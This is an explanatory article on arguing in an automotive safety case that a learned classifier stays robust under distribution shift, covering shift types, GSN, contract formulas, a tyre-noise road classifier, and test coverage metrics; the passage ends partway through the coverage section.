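# Arguing in a safety case that a learned classifier will work outside its development conditions

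## What the robustness claim says

The robustness claim is that a learned classifier will still meet its safety requirement when conditions differ from those of its development. It is part of the argument a maker has to give that the classifier is good enough for its job, where a mistake could hurt someone. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs with and without a pedestrian. In a learned classifier, an algorithm fits the sorting rule to examples that already carry the right answer. The result is a large set of numbers that engineers can't check line by line against a specification. Carmakers use such classifiers to read traffic signs, recognise people in the road and judge how slippery the surface is.

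### Why a good score may not carry over

*Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) describes a classifier of road grip. The team recorded about 30 hours of driving in an all-wheel-drive electric car on winter tyres, roughly 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 on snow or ice, and used an optical sensor to provide the correct label for each moment. The classifier receives only signals that a production car already has, such as wheel speeds and wheel torques, and outputs "grip" or "slip". One version, an ensemble of decision trees, correctly identified 98 percent of the grip samples and 92 percent of the slip samples in data held out from training.

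These figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Hariharan and colleagues cut the recordings into four-second windows, starting a new one every tenth of a second, and then divided the windows between the training set and the test set. Neighbouring windows share 3.9 of their 4 seconds, so a classifier that had only memorised particular drives would do well on the test. They acknowledge the overlap, but report only qualitative results on whole unseen drives. All the data also came from one kind of car, so even a flawless split would leave other kinds untested.

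Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025), in *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on cameras left out of its training data. They trained it to tell dry, wet and snowy roads apart in images from 45 fixed roadside cameras in New York State. When every camera appeared in both the training and the validation data, the image classifier was right 80.8 percent of the time. When they kept whole cameras out of training, accuracy fell to 69.1 percent. Adding weather forecasts as a second input raised these figures to 86.8 and 80.7 percent, which narrowed the gap from 11.7 to 6.1 percentage points.

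Training again on only half of the cameras barely changed the score on familiar cameras, from 86.8 to 86.7 percent, but lowered the score on unfamiliar ones from 80.7 to 77.5 percent. A team that measured only the familiar-camera score would have concluded that the discarded cameras added nothing useful.

A classifier's score on held-out data estimates its error rate on further data from the same source. Using that score as an estimate for another source requires assuming that both sources produce data with the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption".

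### Development, test and field

Engineers train and tune a classifier in one setting (development), formally measure it in a second (test), and hand it over for use in a third (the field). The data can change between development and test, and again between test and field. If the test set is a slice of the development data, the first change is close to zero and the entire difference falls between test and field, where nobody has measured it. Sutter and colleagues held out whole cameras for testing, which moved some of that difference to the first step, where it lowers the test score instead of first appearing on the road.

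No classifier works everywhere, so a robustness claim needs to define the field conditions it covers. For automated driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function, including restrictions of weather, geography and time of day. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets out a format for describing an ODD as a hierarchy of attributes. BSI (2023) has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions that a vehicle may actually meet, some of which may lie outside the ODD.

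The ODD also differs from what the classifier has learned. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, so no safety claim covers it. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, so the claim covers it, although the classifier may never have learned it. The robustness claim is useful for inputs like this rare sign.

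### How the data can shift

A distribution shift is a difference in statistical make-up between the data used to build or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. Writers usually sort shifts by which probability changes. Let x stand for the input and y for the correct answer.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input, described by p(y|x), stays the same. The standard example, which Hodge and colleagues use, is a camera classifier trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The night pictures are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

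In a label shift, the class frequencies, p(y), change while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Driving data are often unbalanced even before a shift. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) notes that in one widely used set the steering angles cluster around zero, because cars mostly go straight. Hariharan and colleagues report that 97.9 percent of the grip classifier's slip warnings were right, which is what its two recognition rates give when slip and grip are equally common. Suppose a buyer lives somewhere mild, where one window in a hundred is slippery. Out of 10,000 windows, a classifier with the same recognition rates would catch 92 of the 100 slippery ones and raise false alarms on 198 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one warning in three would be right.

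In a concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), changes. A round sign with a red border and the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in France and 50 miles per hour in Britain, so a classifier that reports the limit in kilometres per hour is right in France and wrong in Britain, even though the pictures are nearly identical. General robustness doesn't help, because a fixed classifier gives one answer to one input, and if the right answer depends on something outside the input, it must be wrong in one of the two cases. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because nothing can behave robustly under arbitrary changes in this relation. Developers can either add the missing information, such as the country, to the input or restrict where the classifier is used.

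Real changes in conditions usually involve more than one kind of shift. At night, for example, images are darker and ice is more common. Moving a classifier to another car changes its inputs, and it also causes concept shift if the same pattern of wheel speeds indicates snow with the old tyres but dry asphalt with the new ones. Whether this happens is an empirical question for each pair of cars, and the answer determines whether more varied training data would help.

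### The safety case and how engineers draw it

The robustness claim is made as part of a safety case. The British Ministry of Defence's standard, quoted in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Under this definition, a classifier can be called safe only for a stated use and environment, never in general. The practice grew out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The practice has since spread to driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles and built it around a safety case, according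 to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

A safety case for a whole car is long, and a reader can easily lose track of which test report supports which statement. Many engineers therefore draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, a set of symbols that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the elements:

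- a goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim;
- a strategy, a parallelogram, describes how smaller goals add up to a larger one;
- a solution, a circle, refers to an item of evidence such as a test report;
- a context element gives the scope in which a claim holds, for instance the ODD;
- an assumption, an oval marked A, is a statement that the argument relies on and deliberately doesn't support;
- a justification, an oval marked J, gives the reason for choosing a claim or strategy.

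Arrows with solid heads run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows cannot form loops, so no goal can support itself.

For the grip classifier, the top rectangle might hold the goal "the classifier meets its safety requirement throughout its ODD". A strategy under it could split the argument by road surface, with one smaller goal for snow and another for dry asphalt, each ending in a circle that refers to test drives. An oval beside the top goal might read "the car drives its front wheels when cruising". A sceptical reviewer should check that oval early, because everything under the goal depends on it and nothing in the drawing supports it. The notation makes such a weak point visible but, according to the standard, drawing an argument in GSN doesn't establish that the argument is true.

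### The claim as a formula

The top goal is still loose, since "meets its safety requirement" could mean almost anything. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, tightened it in steps. They began with the strictest demand possible, that for every input the classifier gives exactly the correct answer. No realistic classifier passes. So they borrowed an idea from software engineering, the contract: a component owes its guarantee only when its surroundings keep to certain assumptions. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the contract as

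for all i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all inputs, i is one of them, and M(i) is the output for that input. A(i) is true when the input meets the assumptions, and G is true when the output meets the guarantee. The claim is that the output is acceptable whenever the assumptions hold. M is the whole learned system, including any later processing that filters its raw outputs, so a stray error that a smoothing step removes doesn't count against the system.

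Both letters take work to define. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for G. G must specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden the pedestrian can be, and how many misses in a row can occur before the car does something unsafe. This example concerns an object detector, which locates people as well as recognising them, but G needs the same detail for a plain classifier. G may allow bounded errors, and each safety goal may need its own G.

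A covers the technical system as well as the roads and the weather. The tree-based grip classifier has unusually explicit assumptions. It works only on windows in which the car is cruising: median acceleration under 0.05 g, steering within 10 degrees of straight ahead, wheel speeds within 2 km/h of one another, and limits on turning rate and torque. Other assumptions are easier to miss. The second most important of the classifier's four inputs is the ratio of driven to undriven wheel speeds. The car has all-wheel drive, so this ratio has a clear meaning only because this car model sends its torque to the front wheels when cruising.

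"If A then G" is true of any input that doesn't satisfy the assumptions A, whatever the classifier does with it. An engineer can therefore always make the claim true by adding assumptions that exclude the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Burton lists narrowing the operating conditions among the legitimate remedies, and it often is one. But the car still meets the excluded inputs on the road, and something else must then keep it safe. For this reason, Burton requires a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation.

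Even with sensible assumptions, nobody can prove the contract for every input, and some errors will remain. Burton therefore gives a probabilistic form. Let P(i) be how often input i occurs within the ODD. The system is acceptably safe if

(sum of P(i) over inputs that meet both A and G) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A) ≥ AC

The left side is the share of acceptable outputs among all inputs that meet the assumptions, with each input weighted by its frequency in the field. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest share that the safety goal allows. The requirement for a quantitative criterion comes from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than by a fault. Burton writes that P can never be perfectly characterised for something as complicated as driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

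### Two ways for a shift to break it

The assumptions may stop holding. If the grip classifier is fitted to a car that sends its torque to the rear wheels when cruising, the ratio of driven to undriven wheel speeds no longer means what it meant in training. The claim is then useless, though not false, since it never covered that car. Assumptions can also fail over time in the same vehicle. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) points out that they can lose their validity as the environment changes, as engineers adapt the system to other tasks, or as experience in the field uncovers new conditions that trigger failures.

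The weights can also change while the assumptions hold. The grip classifier recognizes grip 98 percent of the time and slip 92 percent of the time. With an acceptance criterion of 95 percent, which would be far too lax for anything connected to the brakes, the claim holds if one window in three is slippery, as in the recordings, because the weighted share is 96 percent. In a northern winter with 60 percent slippery windows, the share drops to 94.4 percent and the claim fails, though the classifier performs exactly as before on each surface. In the mild country, where one window in a hundred is slippery, the share rises to 97.9 percent, even though two warnings in three are now false. Because a single weighted share can improve while the driver's experience of the system gets worse, there is good reason to write separate guarantees for missed ice and for false alarms.

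Whether a change breaks an assumption or falls under the claim depends partly on what the safety case states. If it states that the car has winter tyres, summer tyres break that assumption, and a reviewer can spot the mismatch from the documents. If it doesn't, the claim also covers cars on summer tyres. These cars were absent from the development data but are now a large share of those in use, and failures may be the first sign of trouble.

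### Deliberate attack is a different claim

In machine learning, "robustness" can also mean resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. Burton's paper distinguishes these attacks from natural disturbances such as sensor noise and bad weather, but includes resistance to both under robustness. Burton and colleagues had earlier listed adversarial inputs and distribution shift as separate causes of failure.

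The formula shows why a safety case should treat resistance to attack separately from robustness to changed conditions. P(i) is a frequency, so an input that turns up once in a billion hardly affects the weighted share. But an attacker who finds that input can present it to the car every time, so its natural rarity no longer limits the risk. Tests for attack resistance also usually involve tiny changes to a given input, whereas a new car model or a first winter can change all the inputs substantially at once. A classifier may therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other. Resistance to attack needs its own argument, normally in a security case, with assumptions about what an attacker can reach and alter.

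## Listing what differs between development, test and field

Engineers first need to list the changes in conditions that the classifier has to withstand, because nobody can judge a robustness claim without knowing them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes how Porsche and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems did this for a classifier that uses tyre noise to tell whether a road is dry. In their safety case, they argue that the classifier still works when its surroundings change, and when the conditions of a later deployment, such as another vehicle configuration, differ from those in which the team developed and tested it.

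### The tyre-noise classifier

Microphones in the wheel housings pick up tyre noise, which the software must use to classify the road in real time as dry or not dry. A road is dry only if there is nothing between tyre and surface, so water, snow and loose sand all make it "not dry". The chassis and powertrain controls use the result to estimate the available traction and adapt their settings to it.

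Porsche sells a similar system. Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain* (2019) describes acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings of the 911 that detect spray. When they do, the stability and traction controls get ready to intervene earlier, and the display advises the driver to switch to a wet-road mode. Burton and colleagues don't say whether their classifier is part of that product.

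If the classifier outputs "not dry" on a dry road, the car behaves more cautiously than it needs to. If it outputs "dry" on a wet road, the controls are set for more grip than the road provides. Only this false "dry" can violate a safety goal, so the team's single safety requirement for the classifier was that it must not output "dry" when the road is not dry. A classifier that never output "dry" would meet this requirement but be useless, so a project like this also needs a target for how often the classifier recognises a dry road.

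The system is designed to err towards "not dry", which is the harmless error. It chooses "not dry" when predictions conflict, and it combines samples from several sensors over several time steps before it outputs "dry". Combining samples should help against a burst of gravel in one wheel housing, but much less against anything that changes the sound at every wheel at once, such as a new set of tyres.

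The car's control functions limited how far they would act on the output of an earlier version of the classifier, so a wrong answer could do little harm. That version therefore needed only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by hardware failures and software errors. Porsche wanted more benefit from the classifier's output and considered loosening those limits. This shifted responsibility onto the classifier and raised its requirement to ASIL B, the second lowest of the standard's four integrity levels, A to D.

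The team already had analyses, simulations and tests from the earlier version, but had not planned them around the new objectives. When the engineers matched this evidence to the new argument, they found gaps. They could reuse some of the results but needed new tests elsewhere. Other projects will probably have the same problem, because a test report written to show that a function works well seldom records which differences between settings it covers.

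### Building the list and cutting it down

The team began with a domain analysis, a systematic study of the conditions in which the system will work and of how each could lead to a dangerous error. They drew on the physics of the sensing and signal processing and on experience with the earlier version. They found that the main influences on the sound were the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels to the microphone. They broke each influence down into its basic properties, which for tyres included the rubber compound, pressure and dimensions. They kept only values that can physically occur, so they listed only tyre sizes that manufacturers make.

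The domain model consisted of all feasible combinations of these properties. The team used it to look for triggering conditions, decide what to test, and judge whether the training data were complete. Even for this comparatively simple function, there were too many combinations to manage.

Experts therefore shortened the list by asking how strongly each property affects the classification and whether its effect depends on other properties. For tyre dimensions, they kept only the smallest and largest sizes. They dropped other combinations because they found no correlation between the parameters that would affect performance beyond each parameter's individual effect.

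Testing only the extremes assumes that nothing worse happens in between, and dropping combinations assumes that the factors don't interact. Both assumptions can fail in a closely related system, described in Schmiedel's (2023) doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Indirekte Schätzung des Fahrbahnnässegrads zur Detektion von gefährlichen Fahrzuständen*. Its sensors measure how much water is on the road from the vibrations that spray sets off in a car's bodywork. According to the thesis abstract, the system was first used in the Porsche 911.

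Schmiedel found little difference between the signals from summer and winter tyres on a laboratory rig with 0.6 millimetres of water. At 1.0 millimetre, the signal from the winter tyre rose clearly while that from the summer tyre stayed near its earlier level. A team that had compared the tyres only at 0.6 millimetres would have removed tread pattern from its list of differences. In real cars, the signal from the wheel arch grew with speed, levelled off and then fell again, so tests at only the lowest and highest speeds would have missed its peak.

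These results don't show that the tyre-noise team cut its list wrongly, because tyre size is a different property from tread pattern, and Schmiedel measured vibration in the bodywork, whereas the tyre-noise classifier uses microphones. There is also evidence that a microphone system can cope with a change of tyres. In 2019, Pepe, Gabrielli and colleagues recorded a data set to study tyre types and microphone placement for detecting wet roads. Their two neural networks reached F-scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 100 percent is perfect) of 95 and 97 percent, and they judged their solution sufficiently robust to changes of tyre type. Still, a safety case that claims the extremes are the worst cases and the factors don't interact needs evidence for both claims. A few tests with mid-sized tyres and a few randomly chosen combinations of factors would be an easy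 way to check them.

Burton and colleagues checked the domain model as a whole. They drove on test tracks and public roads, choosing the conditions from the model's properties so they could see which ones they had covered. They also compared field data with their assumed operating conditions. When no listed property could explain the classifier's behavior, they revised the domain model. They added special cases found on the road to the tests they reran after changes.

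Field tests of this kind reveal a missing factor only if it varies during the drives and causes a visible anomaly. Schmiedel's thesis names two factors that its experiments could not have revealed, ageing and temperature. The sensors sat on a plastic wheel-arch liner, and the work didn't cover how the liner behaves once it has become brittle with age, or at temperatures outside 5 to 25 degrees Celsius. An engineer could drive new cars in mild weather for months without learning about either effect.

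### How the classifier decides

The learning method was adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation, which is much easier to inspect than a neural network. During training, the algorithm turns recordings into lists of features and computes a prototype, a kind of typical example, for each class, placing the prototypes as far apart as it can. It then sets a distance threshold around the dry prototype. In use, the software turns each new sound into the same kind of feature list, x. A fitted polynomial adjusts the dry prototype, p, to the current situation, c, using additional information about the context. The output is "dry" if

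distance between x and p(c) ≤ threshold

and "not dry" otherwise.

Under this rule, if an unlisted factor makes the sound unlike anything in the training data, the sound will probably be far from the dry prototype, and the classifier will output "not dry", which is safe. The domain analysis can therefore concentrate on the dangerous factors, which make a wet road sound like a dry one or move the prototype towards the sound of a wet road.

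The prototypes have the same form as the processed audio signals, so engineers could check by eye that they were plausible. A tiny change in input also never drastically changes the classifier's output, and the team used this smoothness to justify fewer field tests.

The safety case also recorded the method's weaknesses. The classifier generalised poorly because it had only one prototype for dry roads. Adjusting the prototype helped somewhat, but not enough for completely new types of road surface. Widening the threshold would let in more kinds of dry road but also produce more false "dry" outputs. In certain situations, the adjustment also moved the dry prototype slightly towards the region of non-dry roads. This is more serious than the poor generalisation because it raises the risk of a false "dry" output, the one error that matters for safety. The method also had no measure of uncertainty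 apart from the distance to the prototype, and the team proposed adding one, along with out-of-distribution detection.

### What the safety case claimed and what the paper omits

The team drew its argument in GSN. Its top-level claims were that the engineers understood the domain well enough to write complete technical safety requirements, that the learning method was capable of the task, that the training data covered the critical conditions, and that the trained classifier performed well enough. The team also argued for robustness to a changed environment and to other vehicle configurations.

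The paper explains the structure of this argument well enough for a reader to copy the method, but it gives too little evidence for them to judge whether the classifier would work in another Porsche. It mentions an acceptance criterion, which is a certain accuracy for each class on every validation data set, but doesn't state the figure. It also leaves out the number of tests, the error rates and the detailed sub-argument on vehicle configurations.

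Burton and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know how detailed a domain model has to be, or what statistical result should allow a team to stop testing. They argued for robustness qualitatively, with support from structured field tests, and recommended that a qualified outside party examine the case.

### Comparing the three settings

The tyre-noise team organised its list by what shapes the sound, which is a good way to find difficult road conditions but can miss differences that the engineers create themselves. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) calls these differences "domain mismatch". The paper, from the car supplier Bosch, covers networks that locate or outline objects in images, but a plain classifier has the same problem. Images from two cameras can differ statistically even when both cameras face the same street,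 and so can images processed by different software.

The engineers can catch such differences by comparing development, test and field under seven headings: sensor, mounting, processing software, vehicle, environment, users and labelling.

Small differences in mounting can affect a sensor's signal. On the rig, Schmiedel placed two sensors 6 centimetres apart on the wheel-arch liner. Their signals were almost identical at low speeds but diverged at high speeds, because more water came off the tyre opposite one of them. In a later trial, Schmiedel fitted small deflectors to keep running water away from the sensors. The deflectors helped far more in the right wheel arch than in the left, because the two sat at slightly different heights.

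Vehicle parts that seem unrelated to the sensor can affect its signal. The rig held a real wheel-arch liner in an aluminium frame, without the body and axle parts that surround it in a car. In the car, these parts slow the drainage of water from the wheel arch. A film of water then forms on the liner and cushions the impact of new droplets, and turbulence slows the droplets before they arrive. The signal therefore fell at high speed in the car but not on the rig. A table comparing only the liner, sensors and tyres would have shown no differences and missed the cause.

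Processing software often changes between the accuracy measurement and the finished product. For the road-grip classifier, Hariharan and colleagues computed accuracy on single windows of data. For their real-time demonstration, they added a step that smooths the last 30 results to keep the display stable, and they expect it to delay detection by about three seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. They measured accuracy without this step, so the accuracy figures do not reflect the delay.

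The environment can change after the data are complete. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection data sets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The way users drive also changes the input. When Schmiedel drove in a circle, the sensors on the car's sill received a weaker signal than on a straight road, because the turned wheels no longer threw water directly at them.

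Labelling is easy to forget because there are usually no labels in the field, but labels determine what the test measures. According to Abrecht and colleagues, poor labels can make a network look either better or worse than it is. Labelling can also limit what a team studies. Hariharan and colleagues left out wet roads, partly because slipperiness can depend on the thickness of the water film, which they could not measure.

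The safety case itself is another source of entries. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues go through its context, assumptions, justifications and evidence and ask which changes would invalidate the argument. In one of their examples, the safety case for a speech recogniser states that the training data contain adult voices, so a child's voice is a difference that the argument doesn't cover. They do this to design monitors for a system in use, but the same method works before release, when adding a line to the table takes almost no effort.

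Once a difference is in the table, the engineers have to decide what to do about it, and can mark it in one of four ways:

- removed: they make the settings the same, for instance by recording the training data with the microphone that will go into production;
- tested: they measure the classifier's performance on both sides of the difference;
- bounded: they restrict the claim to conditions without the difference, and something in the car or its approval enforces the restriction;
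- assumed away: they accept, without direct evidence, that the difference doesn't matter.

The last mark isn't always a fault, since nobody needs to test, for example, whether paint colour affects a microphone. But each entry with that mark belongs in an assumption oval in the GSN diagram, where a reviewer can see it and object.

The road-grip classifier is a good worked example because Hariharan and colleagues state its limits clearly. They present their work as an early feasibility study and were not writing a safety case. The field column in the table describes a hypothetical case in which a manufacturer puts the tree-based version into ordinary cars tomorrow, and the marks are based on the published evidence.

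| Factor | Development | Test | Field | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Signals that production cars already have | Same | Same kinds of signal | Removed |
| Mounting | As in one electric car platform | Same | Varies with the car's design | Assumed away |
| Processing software | Single four-second windows | Same for the accuracy figures | Smoothed output, about three seconds late | Assumed away |
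| Vehicle | One all-wheel-drive platform on winter tyres | Same | Other platforms and tyres | Assumed away, or bounded if the claim and the approval name this car and these tyres |
| Environment: surface | Dry, damp, snow, ice | Same | Also wet roads, slush and changes of surface | Assumed away |
| Environment: route | Recorded drives | Mostly the same drives, plus some unseen ones | New roads every day | Tested, but without error rates |
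| Users | Mostly mild driving | Same | All driving styles | Bounded: the classifier works only while the car is cruising |
| Labelling | Optical road sensor | Same sensor | None | Assumed away |

In most rows, the test conditions match the development conditions but the field conditions differ, so the test score contains no information about the difference. The surface row is the most worrying because the classifier has never been trained on a wet road, yet in the rain it will still output "grip" or "slip", its only two possible outputs. To bound this difference, the car would need a separate way of recognising water and switching the classifier off, because writing "not for wet roads" in the manual would not stop the software from producing answers.

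The users row gives an example of a proper bound. The software itself checks the acceleration, steering angle and other limits before it accepts a window. When a driver corners hard, the tree-based classifier gives no answer, so hard cornering can't cause a wrong one.

### Looking for differences in the data

A table drawn up by hand contains only differences that somebody thought of. Two-sample tests offer a partial check. They calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of data came from the same distribution. If that would happen very rarely, the engineers conclude that the distributions differ.

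For a single quantity, such as loudness, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value v, it takes the share of development samples at or below v and the share of field samples at or below v. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over v of |F_dev(v) − F_field(v)|

If both sets contain n independent samples from the same distribution, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5 percent of the time. This limit is 0.19 with 100 samples in each set, so the test can easily miss a substantial shift. With a million in each, the limit is 0.002, and the test will flag differences too small to affect a classifier. The size of D therefore matters as much as whether it exceeds the limit.

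Driving data make the calculation harder because successive samples aren't independent. Thirty hours of driving could yield a million windows, but they would overlap like those of the road-grip classifier, and all windows from one drive share the same weather, tyres and driver. Treating them as a million independent samples in the formula would make almost any two sets of drives look different.

Treating each drive as one unit and using a permutation test is safer. Suppose a team has three drives in the old car and three in a new one. It calculates D for the two cars, then reassigns the six drives to two groups of three in every possible way and recalculates D each time. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a D at least as large as the real one. There are 20 assignments, and swapping the two groups leaves D unchanged, so at least 2 of the 20 always match the real value and the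 share can't fall below 10 percent. With three drives per car, no difference, however large, could pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Adding hours to the same drives doesn't lower this minimum, but adding a fourth drive per car lowers it to 2.9 percent, because there are then 70 assignments.

Images and sound consist of thousands of numbers, and testing each number separately can miss a change in how they relate to each other. Training a second classifier to tell development samples from field samples can help detect such changes. If it does better than guessing on drives it has not seen, the two sets differ, and the features it relies on may show how. The cause is sometimes trivial, such as a different audio compression setting, but engineers tend to leave such settings out of the processing row. Picardi and colleagues still list detecting distribution shifts in complex inputs such as images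 as one of the main difficulties in monitoring a learned system.

A two-sample test on inputs doesn't show whether the classifier makes more errors on the new data. It can also miss a concept shift. If new tyres on a wet road sounded like the old tyres on a dry one, the overall mix of sounds might hardly change, while the classifier began to make its most dangerous error. Only labelled field data would reveal this. The tests are most useful for finding rows missing from the table. The engineers trace each large difference to an existing row, or add a row if none explains it.

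### The objection to human lists

Some safety researchers doubt that a list written by people is the right starting point. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), point out that engineers describe an operating domain in terms of road layouts, weather and other road users, whereas a neural network receives arrays of numbers. The limits of what the network can handle need not follow the engineers' categories. Fog, for example, is hard for people but may not be hard for the network. They cite an object detector that labelled a piece of street art as a bus, an error that no list of weather and road types would predict. They argue that relying too heavily on human categories leads to false confidence, and that refining the list and adding data will at best "plug a few more holes".

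Hodge and colleagues describe gaps in what a model has learned about its operating domain. Some arise because the training data were insufficient or wrong, and comparing the development, test and field settings has a fair chance of finding those. Others arise because training failed to make use of data that were there. If a model never learned a traffic sign that was in its training set, a table of differences between the settings would not reveal the gap, because the sign appears in both the training data and the field.

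A model can also succeed by using cues that its makers would not have listed. Abdić, Fridman and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Road Surface Wetness from Audio*, trained a neural network to recognise wet roads from tyre noise and tested it on roads that were not in its training data. Averaged over the classes, it recognised 93.2 percent of the samples correctly. It worked even when the car was standing still, because it could use the noise of vehicles driving past. A list of factors built around the car's own tyres would have left out passing traffic, yet a stationary car on an empty road would lose this cue.

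Other researchers agree that the list can't be complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and that the usual tree-like descriptions are too simple because they don't capture how the elements of a scene relate to one another. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world. They would use the list to plan where and when to record data, and record on real roads so that the unlisted details vary by themselves. A team that drives through 20 towns to collect different road layouts also collects different murals, shop signs and parked cars. This answers much of the objection, except for details that stay the same in every recording. If all the recording cars carry the same camera, driving through more towns won't reveal whether the network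 depends on it.

Another approach is to list measurable properties of the input images. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the French research programme Confiance.AI did this for a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on brightness, rotation (−30 to +30 degrees) and displacement of the part (up to 5 millimetres), which software can check directly on each picture. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same choice for a system that detects runways in images taken by a landing aircraft. Engineers can define its domain by conditions such as position and weather, or by image properties such as brightness and contrast, and the two sets of boundaries don't always match. A safety case needs both descriptions, since a pilot can't plan a flight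 by image contrast. But people also choose which image properties to list, and they can miss differences that matter. For example, a photograph of street art can have ordinary brightness and contrast.

It is also possible to derive the domain from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded operating condition as an anchor point. Any other condition, x, gets a score αᵢ(x) for its closeness to anchor i, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores of all the anchors:

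α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

A condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. If x scores 0.6 for one anchor and 0.5 for another, α(x) = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The method can capture dependencies that experts find hard to write down, such as how an aircraft's landing speed varies with the weather. It improves the boundaries of the domain, but people still have to choose the factors, because its input is a table of recorded parameters. If nobody recorded tyre pressure, the method can't show that tyre pressure matters.

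Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model itself to find out which conditions it can handle, then looking for ways to make the gaps safe at the system level. They would retrain only where a gap is dangerous and nothing else deals with it better. Their process still starts from a human description of the domain, which guides the model's design, and its findings must be translated back into real-world terms before safety engineers can use them. They are unsure how feasible this is.

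Listing the relevant differences was at least partly feasible for the tyre-noise classifier. The engineers could look at the dry prototype, follow how the polynomial moved it, and find the situations in which it moved the wrong way, without guessing what the model responds to. A deep neural network that processes images has no single prototype to look at, and Burton and colleagues expect arguments about robustness to be harder to make for such networks. The objection is therefore much stronger for a camera system than for their classifier. In both cases, engineers still need the list to plan their recordings and to show a reviewer what they have compared. But a claim that nothing is missing needs evidence from outside the list, such as unexplained anomalies in field tests, differences found by two-sample tests, or an inspection of the model.

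## Measuring whether tests cover field conditions

Once engineers have a list of factors, they can use a coverage metric to measure how many of the listed conditions appear in their data. The tyre-noise team chose its test drives from such a list, but a reader can't tell from its paper whether the drives covered a tenth of the domain model or nearly all of it. Coverage is easy to calculate but also easy to inflate, and researchers disagree about whether some versions of the metric are related to errors.

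### Counting combinations of conditions

Factors can interact, as tread pattern and water depth did on Schmiedel's rig, so it isn't enough for the tests to include each value of each factor. Testing every full combination of values would catch such interactions, but there are usually far too many. Combinatorial coverage is a compromise in which engineers choose a small number t and check whether the data includes every combination of values for every set of t factors.

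Take an invented tyre-noise classifier with six factors. Vehicle variant, tyre size, rubber compound and speed band have three values each, and road surface and water depth have four. That makes 3⁴ × 4² = 1,296 full combinations. With t = 2, the engineers only need every pair of values, such as a large tyre on concrete. Two three-valued factors form 9 pairs, and there are 6 ways to choose the two factors. A three-valued and a four-valued factor form 12 pairs, with 8 ways to choose them, and the two four-valued factors form 16. The total is

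6 × 9 + 8 × 12 + 1 × 16 = 166

A drive under fixed conditions covers 15 of these pairs, one for each combination of two factors. Covering every pair takes at least 16 drives, because the two factors with four values each form 16 pairs between them. A well-chosen set of 25 drives is enough.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a data set D as

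CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| ÷ |Uₜ|

Here Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in D, Uₜ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars stand for the number of combinations in each set. "Valid" excludes combinations that can't occur, such as a car paired with a tyre size that doesn't fit it.

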